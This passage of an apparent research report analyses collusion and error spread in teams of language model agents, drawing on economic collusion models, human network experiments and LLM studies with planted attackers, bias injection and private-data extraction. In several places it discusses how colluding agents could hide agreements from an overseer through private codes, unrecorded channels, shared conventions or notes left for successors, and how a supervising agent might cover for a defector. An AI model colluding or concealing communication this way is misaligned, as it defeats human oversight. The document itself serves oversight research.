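An overseer of software agents faces a similar choice between reading selected agents' records and flagging suspicious actions. Flagging might miss an agent that only coordinates others. But in Baccara and Bar-Isaac's model, members cooperate because they will meet again and can hurt one another. A subagent that Claude Code starts for one bounded task has much less reason than a member of a long-running team to fear later punishment by a teammate.

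### When the supervisor has a reason to stay silent

The groups above hide from an outside authority, whereas *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985), the working-paper version of a 1986 article, considers collusion with someone whose job is to report misconduct. In the model, a principal wants work done, a worker (whom Tirole calls the agent) does it, and a supervisor observes the worker. The supervisor knows more than the principal about the worker's effort, and the supervisor and worker can make side payments that the principal cannot see. Tirole argues that in practice these are mostly favours rather than money.

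A simplified version of the model shows what honest reporting costs. Suppose the supervisor has evidence of bad work, which it can hide but not forge, and a report would cost the worker an amount D. The worker will give up as much as D to prevent the report. Some value may be lost in a secret transfer, so let λ be the value to the supervisor of each unit the worker gives up, where λ is between 0 and 1. The best possible bribe is then worth λD to the supervisor. To make reporting at least as attractive, the principal must offer a reward r for evidence such that

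r ≥ λD.

If the penalty is 100 and half the value of a bribe is lost, a reward of 50 is enough. If no value is lost, the reward has to be 100. A smaller reward still makes misconduct more expensive for the worker. With λ at one half and a reward of 20, the worker must give up at least 40 to match it.

The condition also shows why harsher penalties can backfire. Raising the penalty from 100 to 300 raises the most the worker would pay for silence, so the minimum reward rises from 50 to 150. If the principal leaves the reward at 50, the worker can buy silence and avoid the higher penalty, even though the lower one was enforceable.

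Very large rewards create the opposite problem, because the supervisor could ask the worker to do bad work on purpose, report it, and compensate the worker out of the reward. If half the value is lost in transfer, the supervisor must pay 200 to compensate the worker for a penalty of 100. Ignoring any effort the worker saves, the reward should therefore lie between λD and D/λ, or between 50 and 200 in this example. As secret transfers become more efficient, this range narrows until only r = D remains.

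Even that reward can fail if the two sides make their deal before the work begins. In Tirole's example, a worker makes parts and an engineer checks a sample for faults. The principal sees only that the parts were delivered. Without side payments, the principal can base the worker's pay on the engineer's reports and pay the engineer a fixed wage, so the engineer has no reason to lie.

With unrestricted side payments, the engineer and the worker care about their joint income. If that income falls with each reported fault, the engineer can hide faults. If it rises, they gain from bad work. If it stays constant, the engineer can promise in advance to repay the worker for any penalty, which removes the worker's reason to be careful. In this example, the engineer's reports become worthless, and the principal would not hire an engineer.

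Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, extend the model to a deal made in advance, in which the worker pays the supervisor not to monitor at all. They find that the principal can ignore this threat if monitoring is likely to produce information at low cost.

Supervision can still be useful when side payments are possible. If the principal can also see a result that depends on the quality of the work, such as how often the parts break, it can tie the supervisor's pay to that result. The supervisor then has its own reason to make the worker perform.

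Adding a layer of supervision can still create an opportunity for collusion, because a supervisor who gives the principal better information is also someone the worker can pay to withhold it. If supervision follows the channels, the seven-agent star has one supervisor (the planner), while the tree has three (the root and the two middle managers). In the tree, evidence about a specialist at the bottom must pass through a manager and then the root to reach the people in charge. Either can suppress it, so each must receive a reward of at least λD for reporting it. If each independently withheld one report in ten, 81 percent of reports would get through, compared with 90 percent in the star.

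No court will enforce a secret deal, so the parties need some other reason to keep it. Tirole argues that long relationships provide one, because each side can return favours later. He gives this as one reason organizations use outside consultants and move civil servants between posts. By the same reasoning, a reviewing agent that is replaced after each job has less opportunity to trade favours than one that always checks the same teammate.

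An orchestrator that checks its subagents' work and reports to a user is much like Tirole's supervisor. It is less clear what would count as payment between agents, but the agents on the German wiki shared answers, so useful information might serve as a favour. The condition on r also assumes that the supervisor cares only about its income. An agent that reports misconduct because of its training may need no reward, and one that has a reason other than payment to stay silent may ignore the reward.

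### Cooperation when agents see only their neighbours

In a repeated game, players can cooperate without an enforceable contract if defecting now means losing cooperation later. Baccara and Bar-Isaac knew of only one earlier paper on how an organization's structure affects behaviour in such games. That paper, by Ben-Porath and Kahneman (1996), is about which players can observe which others.

For example, suppose that in each round, each of the seven agents can give up 3 points so that every other agent gains 1 point. If all contribute, each earns 6 − 3 = 3 points per round. Each agent sees only its neighbours' choices and does not learn its score until the end. If an agent sees a neighbour stop contributing, it stops permanently in the next round. After each round, the game continues with probability δ.

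When one agent defects, its neighbours stop one round later, their neighbours stop a round after that, and so on. The defector saves 3 points in every round, but it eventually loses 1 point per round from each of the other agents. Counting future points by the chance that the game lasts long enough to pay them, defection brings no gain if

δ^d₁ + … + δ^d₆ ≥ 3,

where d₁ to d₆ are the defector's distances to the other six agents. Longer paths delay the punishment and make each term smaller.

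A further condition is that a witness must be willing to stop contributing. If stopping would spread the collapse to agents that have not noticed the defection, the witness may prefer to keep contributing and conceal the defection. The table gives both limits on δ for the agent with the most to gain from defecting.

| Graph of seven agents | Most tempted agent | Smallest δ that deters defection | Average length of game at that δ, in rounds | Largest δ at which a witness would stop |
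|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | Any | 0.500 | 2.0 | No limit |
| Star | Specialist | 0.681 | 3.1 | 0.600 |
| Ring | Any | 0.691 | 3.2 | No limit |
| Two-level binary tree | Bottom specialist | 0.758 | 4.1 | 0.763 |
| Chain | End agent | 0.805 | 5.1 | 0.834 |

In the star, the threat never deters a specialist. Deterrence requires a δ of at least 0.681, but above 0.600 the planner does better by tolerating the defection. If the planner stopped, it would save 3 points per round but soon lose the contributions of the other five specialists, so it has a reason to cover for the defector even without a bribe. In the tree and the chain, the threat works only within a narrow range of δ.

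Deterring defection requires almost the same δ in the ring as in the star, but the ring has no such problem. Every agent has two neighbours, so if one conceals a defection, the other still sets off the collapse from the opposite side. The first neighbour would lose more than it gained by hiding the defection.

Messages can make up for limited observation if they travel faster than the collapse. If a witness can alert the whole team at once, everyone can respond in the next round, and the smallest δ that deters defection falls to 0.500 in every graph. Messages that move one channel per round do not lower this threshold, because they arrive no sooner than the collapse itself.

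The witness must still have an incentive to report. In the star, the planner would lose as much by sending a warning that makes everyone stop as it would by stopping itself. Messages are more useful when agents can withhold help from the defector alone, because the witness can then name the defector without ending cooperation among the rest.

False accusations are another difficulty. When an agent has only one neighbour, the team has to weigh that neighbour's word against the agent's own. When two agents observe the same teammate, the team can penalise both if their reports differ, so that neither gains by lying alone. A second witness also makes bribery cost more. In the earlier example, with a penalty of 100 and half the value lost in transfer, a single witness needed a reward of 50 to refuse the bribe. If either of two witnesses could report the misconduct, the worker would have to bribe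 both, and a reward of 25 for each would be enough to prevent this. Every agent in the ring has two neighbours, whereas the star, tree and chain contain agents with only one.

If a colluding group sends an announcement to all its members, an overseer may see it too. The group may have to accept slower punishment to lower the risk of exposure.

The model applies to software agents only if they expect to meet again and let that expectation affect their choices. No threat would deter the Byzantine agents in the Stag Hunt experiment, because the experimenters set them to defect. Players in that experiment also saw everyone's choices after each round, so its ring network tested the effect of missing messages, not the delay that arises when agents can't see what distant agents do.

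## Evidence from human groups and human conspiracies

Contagion models and games can predict a graph's effect only after we specify how team members behave. Psychologists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology began observing that behaviour in the late 1940s by controlling who could write to whom in small groups of people. Alex Bavelas, who developed the procedure, asked in 1950 whether one communication pattern might lead to much better performance than another when both were logically adequate for the task. Later researchers studied harder tasks, groups whose members wanted different things, and real conspiracies.

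### Five people around a partitioned table

In *Some Effects of Certain Communication Patterns Upon Group Performance*, the thesis behind a well-known 1951 article, Leavitt (1949) seated groups of five students around a table divided by partitions. The students could pass written messages through slots, and Leavitt closed some slots to create four graphs: a star (the "wheel"), a ring (the "circle"), a chain, and a "Y", in which the hub has three contacts, one of whom is connected to the fifth member. Twenty groups each solved 15 problems using only one of the graphs.

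In each problem, every member had a card showing five of six possible symbols, and only one symbol appeared on all five cards. The problem ended when all five members had signalled an answer. In any connected graph, n people need at least 2(n − 1) messages for this task, with n − 1 to collect the information in one place and n − 1 to send out the answer. The minimum is therefore 8 messages for five people and would be 12 for the seven-agent team.

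The minimum time does depend on the graph. If each person can send one message per step, the star needs five steps because the hub must send four answers one after another. The ring can finish in three steps, but this takes 14 messages. Leavitt therefore expected the ring to be the fastest, but the star was faster than the ring. The table gives averages over the five groups in each graph. For speed and messages, it uses each group's best correct trial.

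| Graph of five people | Fastest solution, seconds | Fewest messages | Errors, all 15 problems | Errors, last 8 problems | Enjoyment of own job, 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 50.4 | 19.6 | 16.6 | 7.6 | 65.6 |
| Chain | 53.2 | 11.2 | 9.8 | 2.8 | 62.3 |
| Y | 35.4 | 9.8 | 2.6 | 0.0 | 58.4 |
| Star | 32.0 | 8.0 | 9.8 | 0.6 | 46.7 |

The star groups usually had a stable routine by the fourth or fifth problem. The outer members sent their information to the member at the hub, who worked out the answer and sent it back. The ring groups never settled on a routine. Most of their members reported that they just sent messages until they received an answer or could work one out. The evidence on speed is weaker than the evidence on messages because times varied widely within each graph. On the last problem, for example, the chain groups took from 28 to 220 seconds.

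Position also affected whom members saw as their leader. All 23 star members who thought their group had a leader named the hub. About half the ring members named a leader, and their choices were scattered. Hubs in the star rated their enjoyment at 97 out of 100, while the averages for the four outer positions ranged from 20 to 43. Ring members enjoyed their jobs more but had less confidence in their group's answers.

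The star's error count is misleading because one group made 34 of the 49 errors. Its hub mistook incoming information for answers and passed it on as such, starting an error cascade from which the group took several problems to recover. The outer members had trouble stopping the cascade because each wrong symbol in Leavitt's task is missing from only one of the five cards, so at most one of the four recipients can see from their own card that the hub's answer is impossible. Leavitt also suggested that people who depend on one source come to see their role as sending information and waiting for an answer, and so accept whatever they receive.

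Ring groups made more errors but corrected 61 percent of them before the problem ended, compared with 37 percent in the chain and 38 percent in the Y. Their members also sent more messages pointing out that an answer was impossible. It is less clear that the ring corrected errors better than the star. The star's averages imply that its groups corrected 78 percent of their errors, although most of those errors came from the one confused group.

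The communication graph also affected how a useful idea spread. Some members realized that they could save time by sending only the symbol missing from their card. In the two ring groups where this happened, all five members adopted the method. At least one member discovered it in all five chain groups, three Y groups and four star groups, but only one chain group and one star group adopted it fully. In another star group, a member who suggested it was ordered not to use it. There were too few groups to establish a general effect, but they illustrate how a hub can block improvements as well as errors.

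Leavitt explained most of the differences by centrality. A position's centrality is the sum of all distances in the graph divided by the sum of distances from that position. In the five-person star, the hub has a centrality of 32/4 = 8 and everyone else has 32/7, or about 4.6. The differences between each position's centrality and the highest in its graph add up to 0 for the ring, 7.4 for the chain, 9.8 for the Y and 13.6 for the star. The total is also 0 for the complete graph, so Leavitt predicted that groups using it would behave much like those in a ring.

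### Organizing the group takes time

A group with many channels can ignore most of them. Seven people in a complete graph could work as a star, but they would first have to agree on a hub. In a star, the graph determines the hub. *The Impact of Certain Communication Nets Upon Organization and Performance* (Guetzkow and Simon, 1955) therefore examined how the graph affects both the way a group organizes itself and how well it performs.

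*A simulation study of one and two level hierarchical communication networks* (Shane, 1976) reports no difference in the best times that groups in a star, ring or complete graph could reach once they had developed an efficient way of working. On this view, the graph mostly affects how hard it is to get organized. The network researcher David Lazer, quoted in Zenpundit's *Speaking of Utilizing “Tribal” Forms*, similarly concludes that complete graphs can outperform stars, but that the groups in the early experiments usually used complete graphs badly.

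Marvin Shaw, another researcher in this tradition, objected that Guetzkow and Simon had shown only a correlation between organization and efficiency. Groups might organize because they are becoming efficient, or a third factor might cause both. Shane also describes a 1958 series of experiments by Schein that counts against the claim that organization produces efficiency. The two were perfectly correlated by the end, but efficiency developed first.

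The early differences may also have been temporary because groups improve with practice. Burgess (1968) kept groups working for far longer and found that the star and the ring reached similar steady rates of solution, after 200 to 300 problems for star groups and 500 to 600 for ring groups. Leavitt's 15 problems therefore covered only the beginning of learning. In Shane's simulations of four-person groups, the ring and the complete graph also reached similar performance, but the complete graph reached it sooner.

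*Changing Small-Group Communication Networks* (1962) found that groups working in identical networks differed in efficiency, organization and satisfaction if they had previously worked in different ones. Comparing graphs could therefore give different results for a new team, a practised team and a team whose graph has just changed.

### Harder tasks

Leavitt's task only requires one person to combine five short lists, which a hub can do easily. *Shared language in the team network-performance association* (Reagans, Volvovsky and Burt, 2023) summarizes Shaw's 1964 review of 36 experiments, whose tasks also included mathematics, sentence completion and discussion problems. Centralized groups did better on the simple tasks and decentralized groups on the complex ones.

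A likely reason is that a complex task can overload the hub while the others wait. Leavitt had already suggested that people in central positions make errors when they receive too much information under time pressure. Results for simple tasks also varied. Shane notes that Shaw's 1954 experiment found the ring somewhat faster than the star in groups of four, whereas Leavitt found the opposite in groups of five.

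Some tasks also require group members to agree on what words mean. In a 1952 experiment by Christie and colleagues, groups had to identify multicoloured marbles that were hard to describe. Groups that developed a shared vocabulary were more accurate, and decentralized groups were more likely to develop one.

Reagans and colleagues tested this with 77 teams that identified abstract shapes over 15 trials. Centralized teams took longer to develop a shared language, but that language improved their accuracy more. They suggest that people in close contact quickly settle on an obvious name. Several of the shapes look like a rabbit, so a team that agrees early to call one "bunny" may later confuse it with another. Outer members of a star can keep using different names for longer, which gives the team more names to choose from. Teams in networks that combined features of both designs developed a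 language as fast as the decentralized teams, gained as much from it as the centralized ones, and performed best.

The same process could matter for covert coordination, because a private code is also a shared language. If the result carries over, agents with many direct channels would agree on a code sooner, while agents connected through a hub might end up with a less ambiguous one. But the teams had no reason to hide what they meant, so the experiment does not show which graph would produce a code that is hard for an overseer to recognize.

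### Sparse and dense networks in shared search

In other studies, every group member works on the same problem and can copy other members' solutions. Lazer and Friedman (2007) simulated this process and found that a sparse network, in which each agent could see only nearby agents, eventually did better than a complete graph. Mason and Watts (2012) had people search a hidden map for the best place to drill for oil. They compared eight networks and found that those with short paths did better.

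An example with the seven agents shows how a sparse network can help. Suppose one agent has a decent solution. In each round, every agent without it tries once to find a better one, then, if a neighbour already had the decent solution, copies it and stops searching. In the complete graph, the other agents make six attempts before everyone has copied. In the ring, they make 6 + 4 + 2 = 12. If each attempt has a 10 percent chance of success, the team finds the better solution 47 percent of the time in the complete graph and 72 percent of the time in the ring.

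This advantage depends on how agents copy. *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance* (2016) shows by simulation that sparse networks do better when agents copy the contact with the best result, while dense networks do better when they copy the most common solution among their contacts. Agents that copy the best result can all converge on an early find, so slowing them down helps. Agents that copy the most common solution are already slow to take up a new one, so they benefit more from a network that spreads information quickly.

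The two copying rules differ much as simple and complex contagion do. One successful contact is enough to trigger copying under the first rule, but a solution needs wider support under the second. The simulations show that the copying rule could explain why the two studies disagree, but they do not establish it as the cause because the studies also used different problems.

The difficulty of the problem could also explain the disagreement. Some problems have traps, which are solutions that every small change makes worse even though a much better solution exists elsewhere. *Problem Complexity in Parallel Problem Solving* (2014) reports Mason's suspicion that networks with long paths do better in the long run only on problems with these traps. In the simulations of *Impact of centrality on cooperative processes* (2016), the graph had no apparent effect on problems without traps. On difficult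 problems, the best graph had a central node connecting several clusters, so describing it only as sparse or dense would be incomplete.

The disagreement also exists among studies of real people, not only between those studies and simulations. In a data science competition described in *Impact of network structure on collective learning*, people in networks that spread information slowly found better solutions in every trial than people in networks that spread it quickly. Mason and Watts's result therefore cannot be a general rule about human groups.

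Changing when members copy each other is one way to get both benefits. *Copy or collaborate?* (2025) models groups whose members first work together on new solutions and later copy the best one. When members collaborated for at least one round before copying, groups in a complete graph outperformed groups in a chain, both in their best solution and on average. A builder may therefore be able to prevent early convergence by delaying copying instead of removing channels.

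### When members want different outcomes

Everyone in those groups benefited from the same result. The members of a price-fixing ring, or of a team of agents with different users, may all want to coordinate but disagree about which arrangement to choose. Choi and Lee (2014), in *Communication, Coordination, and Networks*, studied this with a four-player game. The players gained only if they all chose the same action, but each had a different favourite. Before choosing, they exchanged non-binding messages through a complete graph, a star, a chain or a kite (a triangle with a fourth player attached to one corner).

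How often groups coordinated and how they divided the gains both varied with the network. Groups settled on a player's favourite more often when that player held a hub position. Giving players more time to talk made coordination more frequent and outcomes more equal. Most successful coordination came from groups whose messages had converged before the players chose.

That last finding is encouraging for an overseer, because messages may reveal an agreement before anyone acts on it. The results also suggest that limiting how long agents can talk could hinder collusion, although it would hinder legitimate coordination too. A hub's influence over the terms is a separate concern, because a planner in a star might steer the specialists toward an arrangement that suits it even if none of them is colluding with it.

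### Price-fixers, smugglers and hijackers

Baker and Faulkner (1993), in *The Social Organization of Conspiracy*, studied three conspiracies among American manufacturers in the 1950s to fix the prices of switchgear, transformers and turbines. Unlike laboratory groups, the conspirators had to hide what they were doing. Baker and Faulkner used archival records, chiefly sworn testimony to a Senate committee, to reconstruct who had communicated with whom about the schemes.

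Switchgear and transformers were relatively standardized, so the firms could coordinate prices or bids by fairly simple rules. Large turbines were built to order, so the conspirators had to discuss more information for each contract. If efficiency had determined the structure of the conspiracies, the laboratory results would predict centralized networks for switchgear and transformers and a decentralized one for turbines.

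Baker and Faulkner found the opposite. The switchgear and transformer networks were decentralized, and the turbine network was centralized. They concluded that the need for concealment shaped the networks more than the need for efficiency did. The conspirators in the simpler schemes could spread out their contacts, while the turbine conspirators needed closer discussion among a central group. The study covered only three cases from one industry, so other differences between the markets could also have contributed.

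They also found that people with more direct contacts in a conspiracy were more likely to be convicted, probably because more co-conspirators could testify against them. This supports the assumption in some formal models of covert networks that central members run a greater risk. But witnesses supplied much of the evidence for both the contacts and the verdicts, so a central member whom few witnesses mentioned would appear to have few contacts and would also be harder to convict.

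Morselli, Giguère and Petit (2007), in *The Efficiency/Security Trade-off in Criminal Networks*, argue that the balance between efficiency and security depends on how soon a group must act. A drug-importing business has to complete deals regularly to make money, so its members must communicate often. A terrorist group preparing one attack can wait, so its members can communicate as little as possible. The paper compares a drug-importing network in Montreal, known from police wiretaps, with a published map of the network behind the September 11, 2001 attacks. The drug network had a busy core, while the hijackers' network was more spread out and had no comparable core.

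This comparison is suggestive, but the two maps came from different kinds of records. Wiretaps record conversations and tend to pick up people who talk to those already under surveillance. A map made after an attack can include old friendships and shared addresses that were not being used for communication. Some of the difference in shape could therefore come from how investigators found the links. The evidence from both cases, like that from the price-fixing conspiracies, also excludes groups that nobody discovered.

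### What carries over to software agents

Some of Leavitt's findings depend on information, and those should apply most directly to software. An outer member of a star, whether a student or a language model, receives information only from the hub and may have no data to check the hub's answer against. Giving each outer member some independent evidence would help in both cases. Adding another copy of the same model may help less, because the copies can miss the same errors. Members in Leavitt's task could recognize an impossible answer because they held different cards, even if they all reasoned the same way.

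The time human groups need to get organized may carry over poorly to teams of language model agents. Leavitt imagined "idealized and standardized automatons" that would immediately achieve the theoretical minimum time. Copies of one language model are not that predictable, but they may share conventions that human strangers lack. For example, if every agent sees the same numbered list of teammates, all of them might treat the first agent on the list as the hub without discussing it. A team on a complete graph could then work as an efficient star almost at once. Shared conventions would also make collusion easier, because copies could settle on a plan with fewer messages for an overseer to notice.

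Agents also differ from people in how they learn over hundreds of problems. People in Burgess's experiment remembered earlier rounds, but an agent that starts each job with a fresh context does not, unless it can read notes or a shared board. Restarting agents between jobs could therefore interrupt the development of a routine or a private code, but it would have little effect if the agents could leave instructions for their successors in a file.

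Leavitt's finding that people enjoyed working in a ring more than in a star gives little reason to expect bored or resentful subagents. A language model can produce text that expresses frustration, but Leavitt's explanation relies on human needs for autonomy, recognition and achievement. People's preference for the ring is therefore not a good reason to choose it over a star when building a team of agents.

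Sparse contacts protect a criminal network from an investigator who has to work outward from one arrested member. An overseer with a record of every message can read all the agents' traffic, including exchanges between agents not under suspicion. Splitting into cells then protects colluding agents much less, and they would gain more from disguising their messages or using unrecorded channels. The overseer still has to recognize the collusion in what may be a very large volume of text.

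Reputation and punishment are harder to apply to language model agents. The price-fixers worked in the same industry for years, could retaliate against a firm that broke an agreement, and faced prison if prosecutors caught them. An agent created for one job has less reason to keep a secret agreement, as the economic models imply, but it also has less to lose if it is caught.

Morselli and colleagues' argument about time may apply more easily. Agents that must finish a task within minutes cannot wait weeks between messages as a terrorist cell can, so a colluding group of them would probably favour fast communication over a secure structure. Agents that run for months, or that can leave messages for later agents, could sacrifice more speed for secrecy.

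## Experiments on the spread of errors among language model agents

Errors arose by accident in Leavitt's groups, but researchers who study language model agents usually plant them on purpose. They keep the team and its questions the same, make one agent wrong or biased, change the communication graph, and measure how often the error or bias changes other agents' answers or the team's final answer. They therefore know where the error started, but their results still conflict, with a chain being the safest graph in some experiments and among the most fragile in others.

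### A planted error, step by step

In *Understanding the Information Propagation Effects of Communication Topologies in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) had six GPT-3.5 agents, each with its own role, answer questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Shen and colleagues took 500 questions that the team had answered correctly, made one agent give a wrong answer, and checked whether the team's final answer changed. They began with a complete graph and removed channels at random until only a chain remained.

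Their measure for one question and a team of n agents is

T = (F_1/√d_1 + … + F_n/√d_n)/n.

Here F_i is 1 if changing agent i's answer flips the final answer and 0 otherwise, and d_i is the number of channels agent i has. The square root gives less weight to flips caused by well-connected agents. A flip counts for 0.45 in the complete graph, where every agent has five channels, and for 0.71 in the middle of a chain.

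T was highest in the complete graph and up to 19 percent lower in the chain. Because of the weighting, the number of flips must differ by more than this. If every agent was equally likely to cause a flip, the chain had about 55 percent fewer flips than the complete graph.

Agents in this experiment spoke in a fixed order and could read only what earlier speakers had written, so even in the "complete" graph the first speaker never received a message from another agent.

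### Experiments in which fewer channels were safer

In *NetSafe*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025) let six GPT-4o-mini agents talk in both directions for ten rounds. The agents first answered a question alone. In each later round, they saw their neighbours' latest answers and reasons and could revise their own. One agent, the attacker, had instructions to defend a wrong answer and explain why anyone who disagreed was mistaken.

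With an attacker in the team, the average accuracy of the five normal agents in the star fell from 95.0 to 66.8 percent on 153 factual statements. In the chain it fell from 93.5 to 84.2 percent. The complete graph ended at 80.4 percent, the ring at 78.2 and the tree at 75.0. Without an attacker, the star ended at 92.9 percent, so the attacker caused most of the loss. These figures are for the agents' individual answers, because the team never had to agree on one.

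The star in this experiment was probably a wheel, which is a star whose outer agents are also linked in a ring. Yu and colleagues report a network efficiency of 0.833 for it, where efficiency is the average of one divided by the distance between each pair of agents. A six-agent wheel has exactly this efficiency, whereas a pure star of six agents has 0.667. The outer agents could therefore exchange messages without going through the attacker at the hub, but they still did worse than agents in any other graph.

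*Topology Matters* measures how private information spreads. One agent holds a synthetic private document, and another tries to extract the contents by presenting its questions as necessary for the shared task. The paper reports the share of private details that the attacker's final message contains or clearly implies. With six agents running on Llama-3.1-70B, this share was 25.3 percent in a complete graph, 23.6 in a star with an outer ring, 23.2 in a pure star, 17.0 in a ring, 15.1 in a tree and 13.0 in a chain.

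The star's position in this ranking depends on the averaging method. The published averages count each distinct placement of attacker and target once, and the pure star has only three: attacker at the hub, target at the hub, or neither. Two of these three involve the hub, but a random placement would involve it only a third of the time. Weighting each placement by its probability under random placement lowers the pure star's average to 18.0 percent and raises the ring's to 19.2 percent. Both still leak less than the complete graph and more than the chain.

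Xie and colleagues also found that errors spread most widely in a star, where a single false claim eventually reached every agent. It reached 98 percent of agents in a decentralized team and 92 percent in a layered chain. But the share was only 82 percent in a layered chain with added sideways channels.

Their fitted model may explain why extra channels do not always help an error spread. They estimated that a carrier converts a given contact in one round with probability 0.92 in the layered chain and 0.37 in the decentralized team. If agents responded to each message independently, as the model assumes, this probability should not depend so strongly on the graph. Agents that hear from several teammates seem to give each of them less weight, which is closer to complex contagion.

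### Experiments in which more channels were safer

In *Corrupting Ties*, the chain and the ring were the graphs vulnerable to injected bias. Five agents judged 1,000 cases in each of three tasks, such as predicting whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The experimenters replaced selected answers with "true" if the person was a man and "false" if the person was a woman, and gave a sexist justification for each replacement. They compared every later decision with the same decision in a matched run without replacements.

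Qwen3-8B followed the planted bias most clearly. In the chain, a biased answer from the first agent changed about 25 percent of the second agent's decisions, and a biased answer from the second agent changed 32 percent of the third agent's decisions. In the complete graph and the mesh, few decisions changed unless four of the five agents gave biased answers. Even then, an average of only 12 percent of decisions changed in the complete graph and 10 percent in the mesh.

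*When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) examines faults in the messages that agents exchange. Teams with a "flat" design still completed 53.0 percent of their tasks, compared with 3.3 percent for sequential teams and 3.2 percent for hierarchical ones. The flat design gave later agents an additional direct path to the evidence they needed, so a fault on one path could leave the other intact. The extra path helps less when the fault affects information that both paths depend on.

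The flat design's additional path mainly prevented visible failures and did little to prevent silent ones, which nothing in the system flags. In the runs compared here, all three designs failed silently about 17 percent of the time. Silent failures made up 51.6 percent of the flat design's failures, against about 18 percent for the other two, because flat teams failed in only 32.1 percent of runs and the others in about 95 percent.

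Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) found a different ranking in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*. They put one faulty agent into each of six existing systems, which they classed as linear, flat or hierarchical. On a scale from 0 to 100, scores fell by an average of 5.5 points in the hierarchical systems, 10.5 in the flat ones and 23.7 in the linear ones.

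The hierarchical design did best in one study and about as badly as the sequential one in the other, but "hierarchical" covers different arrangements. In one of Huang and colleagues' hierarchical systems, a judge compares the arguments of two debaters, only one of which is faulty. In their linear systems, a faulty coder passes its program to a tester, which has no second version to compare it with. In both studies, the more robust design gave later agents another source of the information they needed. The six systems also had different roles, prompts and team sizes, so the graph cannot account for the whole difference.

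A team can also suffer from having no channels, because isolated agents cannot catch one another's mistakes, even though they cannot pass errors to one another. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared designs while holding prompts, tools and computing budgets constant. Errors grew by a factor of 17.2 when agents worked separately and the system combined their outputs without checking them, and by a factor of 4.4 when a central coordinator checked the work first.

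*Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) studies the spread of opinions. It uses five graphs of 18 to 42 agents, taken from Twitter follower networks, with four models and 55 policy statements. One agent argues for a statement over ten rounds. After each round, the experimenters ask every other agent a seven-point question about the statement and convert the probabilities of the seven answers into a belief between 0 and 1.

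With a lone persuader, 22 to 52 percent of agents in the densest graph, depending on the model, moved at least 0.10 toward the persuader, compared with 69 to 83 percent in the four sparser graphs. When a second persuader argued the opposite side, the pattern reversed, with 49 to 68 percent moving toward the first persuader in the densest graph and 37 to 55 percent in the others.

The experiment included only one dense graph, and the agents' starting beliefs depended on their distance from the persuaders, so density may not be the cause. Agents that nobody had told to persuade also passed arguments on. With two persuaders, direct exposure to one side was associated with a total shift of 0.16 to 0.32 over the run. For the second persuader's arguments, relayed exposure added between 0.015 and 0.053. Only 0.18 percent of the agents' messages openly reversed a position, so an overseer who read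 only the messages would have missed most of these shifts.

The table puts the main results side by side.

| Study | Team and planted material | Measure | Result by graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | 6 agents, one wrong answer | Weighted rate of flipped final answers | Chain up to 19% below complete graph |
| Yu and colleagues | 6 agents, one attacker for ten rounds | Final accuracy of normal agents on facts | Chain 84%, complete 80%, ring 78%, tree 75%, wheel 67% |
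| Xie and colleagues | One false claim | Final share of agents adopting it | Layered with sideways channels 82%, layered chain 92%, decentralized 98%, star 100% |
| *Topology Matters* | 6 Llama agents, one seeking private details | Share of details leaked | Chain 13%, tree 15%, ring 17%, star 23%, star with outer ring 24%, complete 25% |
| *Corrupting Ties* | 5 Qwen3-8B agents, biased answers | Share of later decisions changed | Complete 12% and mesh 10% with four biased agents; chain 25–32% at the next agent with one |
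| *When Messages Go Wrong* | Faults in messages | Tasks completed | Flat 53%, sequential 3.3%, hierarchical 3.2% |
| Huang and colleagues | 2 to 5 agents, one faulty | Points lost out of 100 | Hierarchical 5.5, flat 10.5, linear 23.7 |
| Kim and colleagues | Agents' own errors | Factor by which errors grow | Central coordinator 4.4, no communication 17.2 |
| *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* | 18 to 42 agents, one persuader | Share of agents moved toward it | Densest graph 22–52%, sparser graphs 69–83% |

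### Where the faulty agent sits and what else its teammates hear

Yu and colleagues put the attacker at the end of the chain, where it had one contact, and at the hub of the wheel, where it had five, so their comparison of the two graphs also compares two positions. In *Corrupting Ties*, position made a large difference within the same graph. A biased answer from the hub of a star changed about 27 percent of the outer agents' decisions and 22 percent of the hub's own later ones. Biased answers from one, two or three of the four outer agents had almost no effect on the hub, while biased answers from all four changed about 13.5 percent of its decisions.

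Position mattered much less in Yu and colleagues' follow-up test on common-sense questions. Accuracy ended at 53.5 percent with the attacker at the hub and 55.5 percent with the attacker in an outer position, compared with 66.7 percent without an attacker. An outer attacker in the wheel could directly reach the hub and two neighbours on the ring, and could keep arguing for ten rounds. In the pure star of *Corrupting Ties*, an outer agent could reach only the hub, and only once, while the hub also received reports from the other three outer agents.

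The number of channels predicts harm poorly in these teams. The complete graph has 15 channels and the wheel has 10, but the wheel did far worse. The share of an agent's incoming messages that come from the attacker is a better predictor. The attacker sent a third of the messages each normal agent received in the wheel, and a fifth in the complete graph. In the ring, it sent half of the messages its two neighbours received and none directly to the other three agents, for an average of a fifth. The average in the chain was a tenth.

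Final accuracy on facts followed nearly the same order. The tree was the exception, with an average of a sixth but an accuracy of only 75 percent, perhaps because an attacker at the root separates the two branches. The same reasoning could explain the persuasion result. Agents in that experiment read a ranked feed of at most ten threads, so a lone persuader in a dense graph probably competed with more authors for space.

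This literature gives less support for an effect of distance from the attacker than later citations suggest. The abstract of the *NetSafe* preprint (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes networks with a greater average distance from attackers as safer, but a heading in its discussion states the opposite. The published version makes neither claim.

Yu and colleagues tested how well the share of shortest paths exposed to the attacker predicts accuracy. They reported an average rank correlation with accuracy of 0.37 for this measure and −0.57 for the attacker's eigenvector centrality, a standard measure that is high when an agent's contacts are themselves well connected. They concluded that the standard measure had failed. But a more central attacker should do more harm, so a successful measure of centrality should correlate negatively with accuracy. Accuracy also fell as the share of exposed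 paths rose, so the sign of the published correlation for that measure is reversed. When both measures are compared in the same direction, centrality is the better predictor, although five graphs are too few to be sure.

The leakage experiment provides more direct evidence about distance. In a ring of six Llama agents, the attacker recovered 29.5 percent of the private details from an immediate neighbour, 15.4 percent from an agent two steps away and 6.1 percent from the agent three steps away. It recovered only 1.3 percent when it and its target were at opposite ends of a chain, five steps apart.

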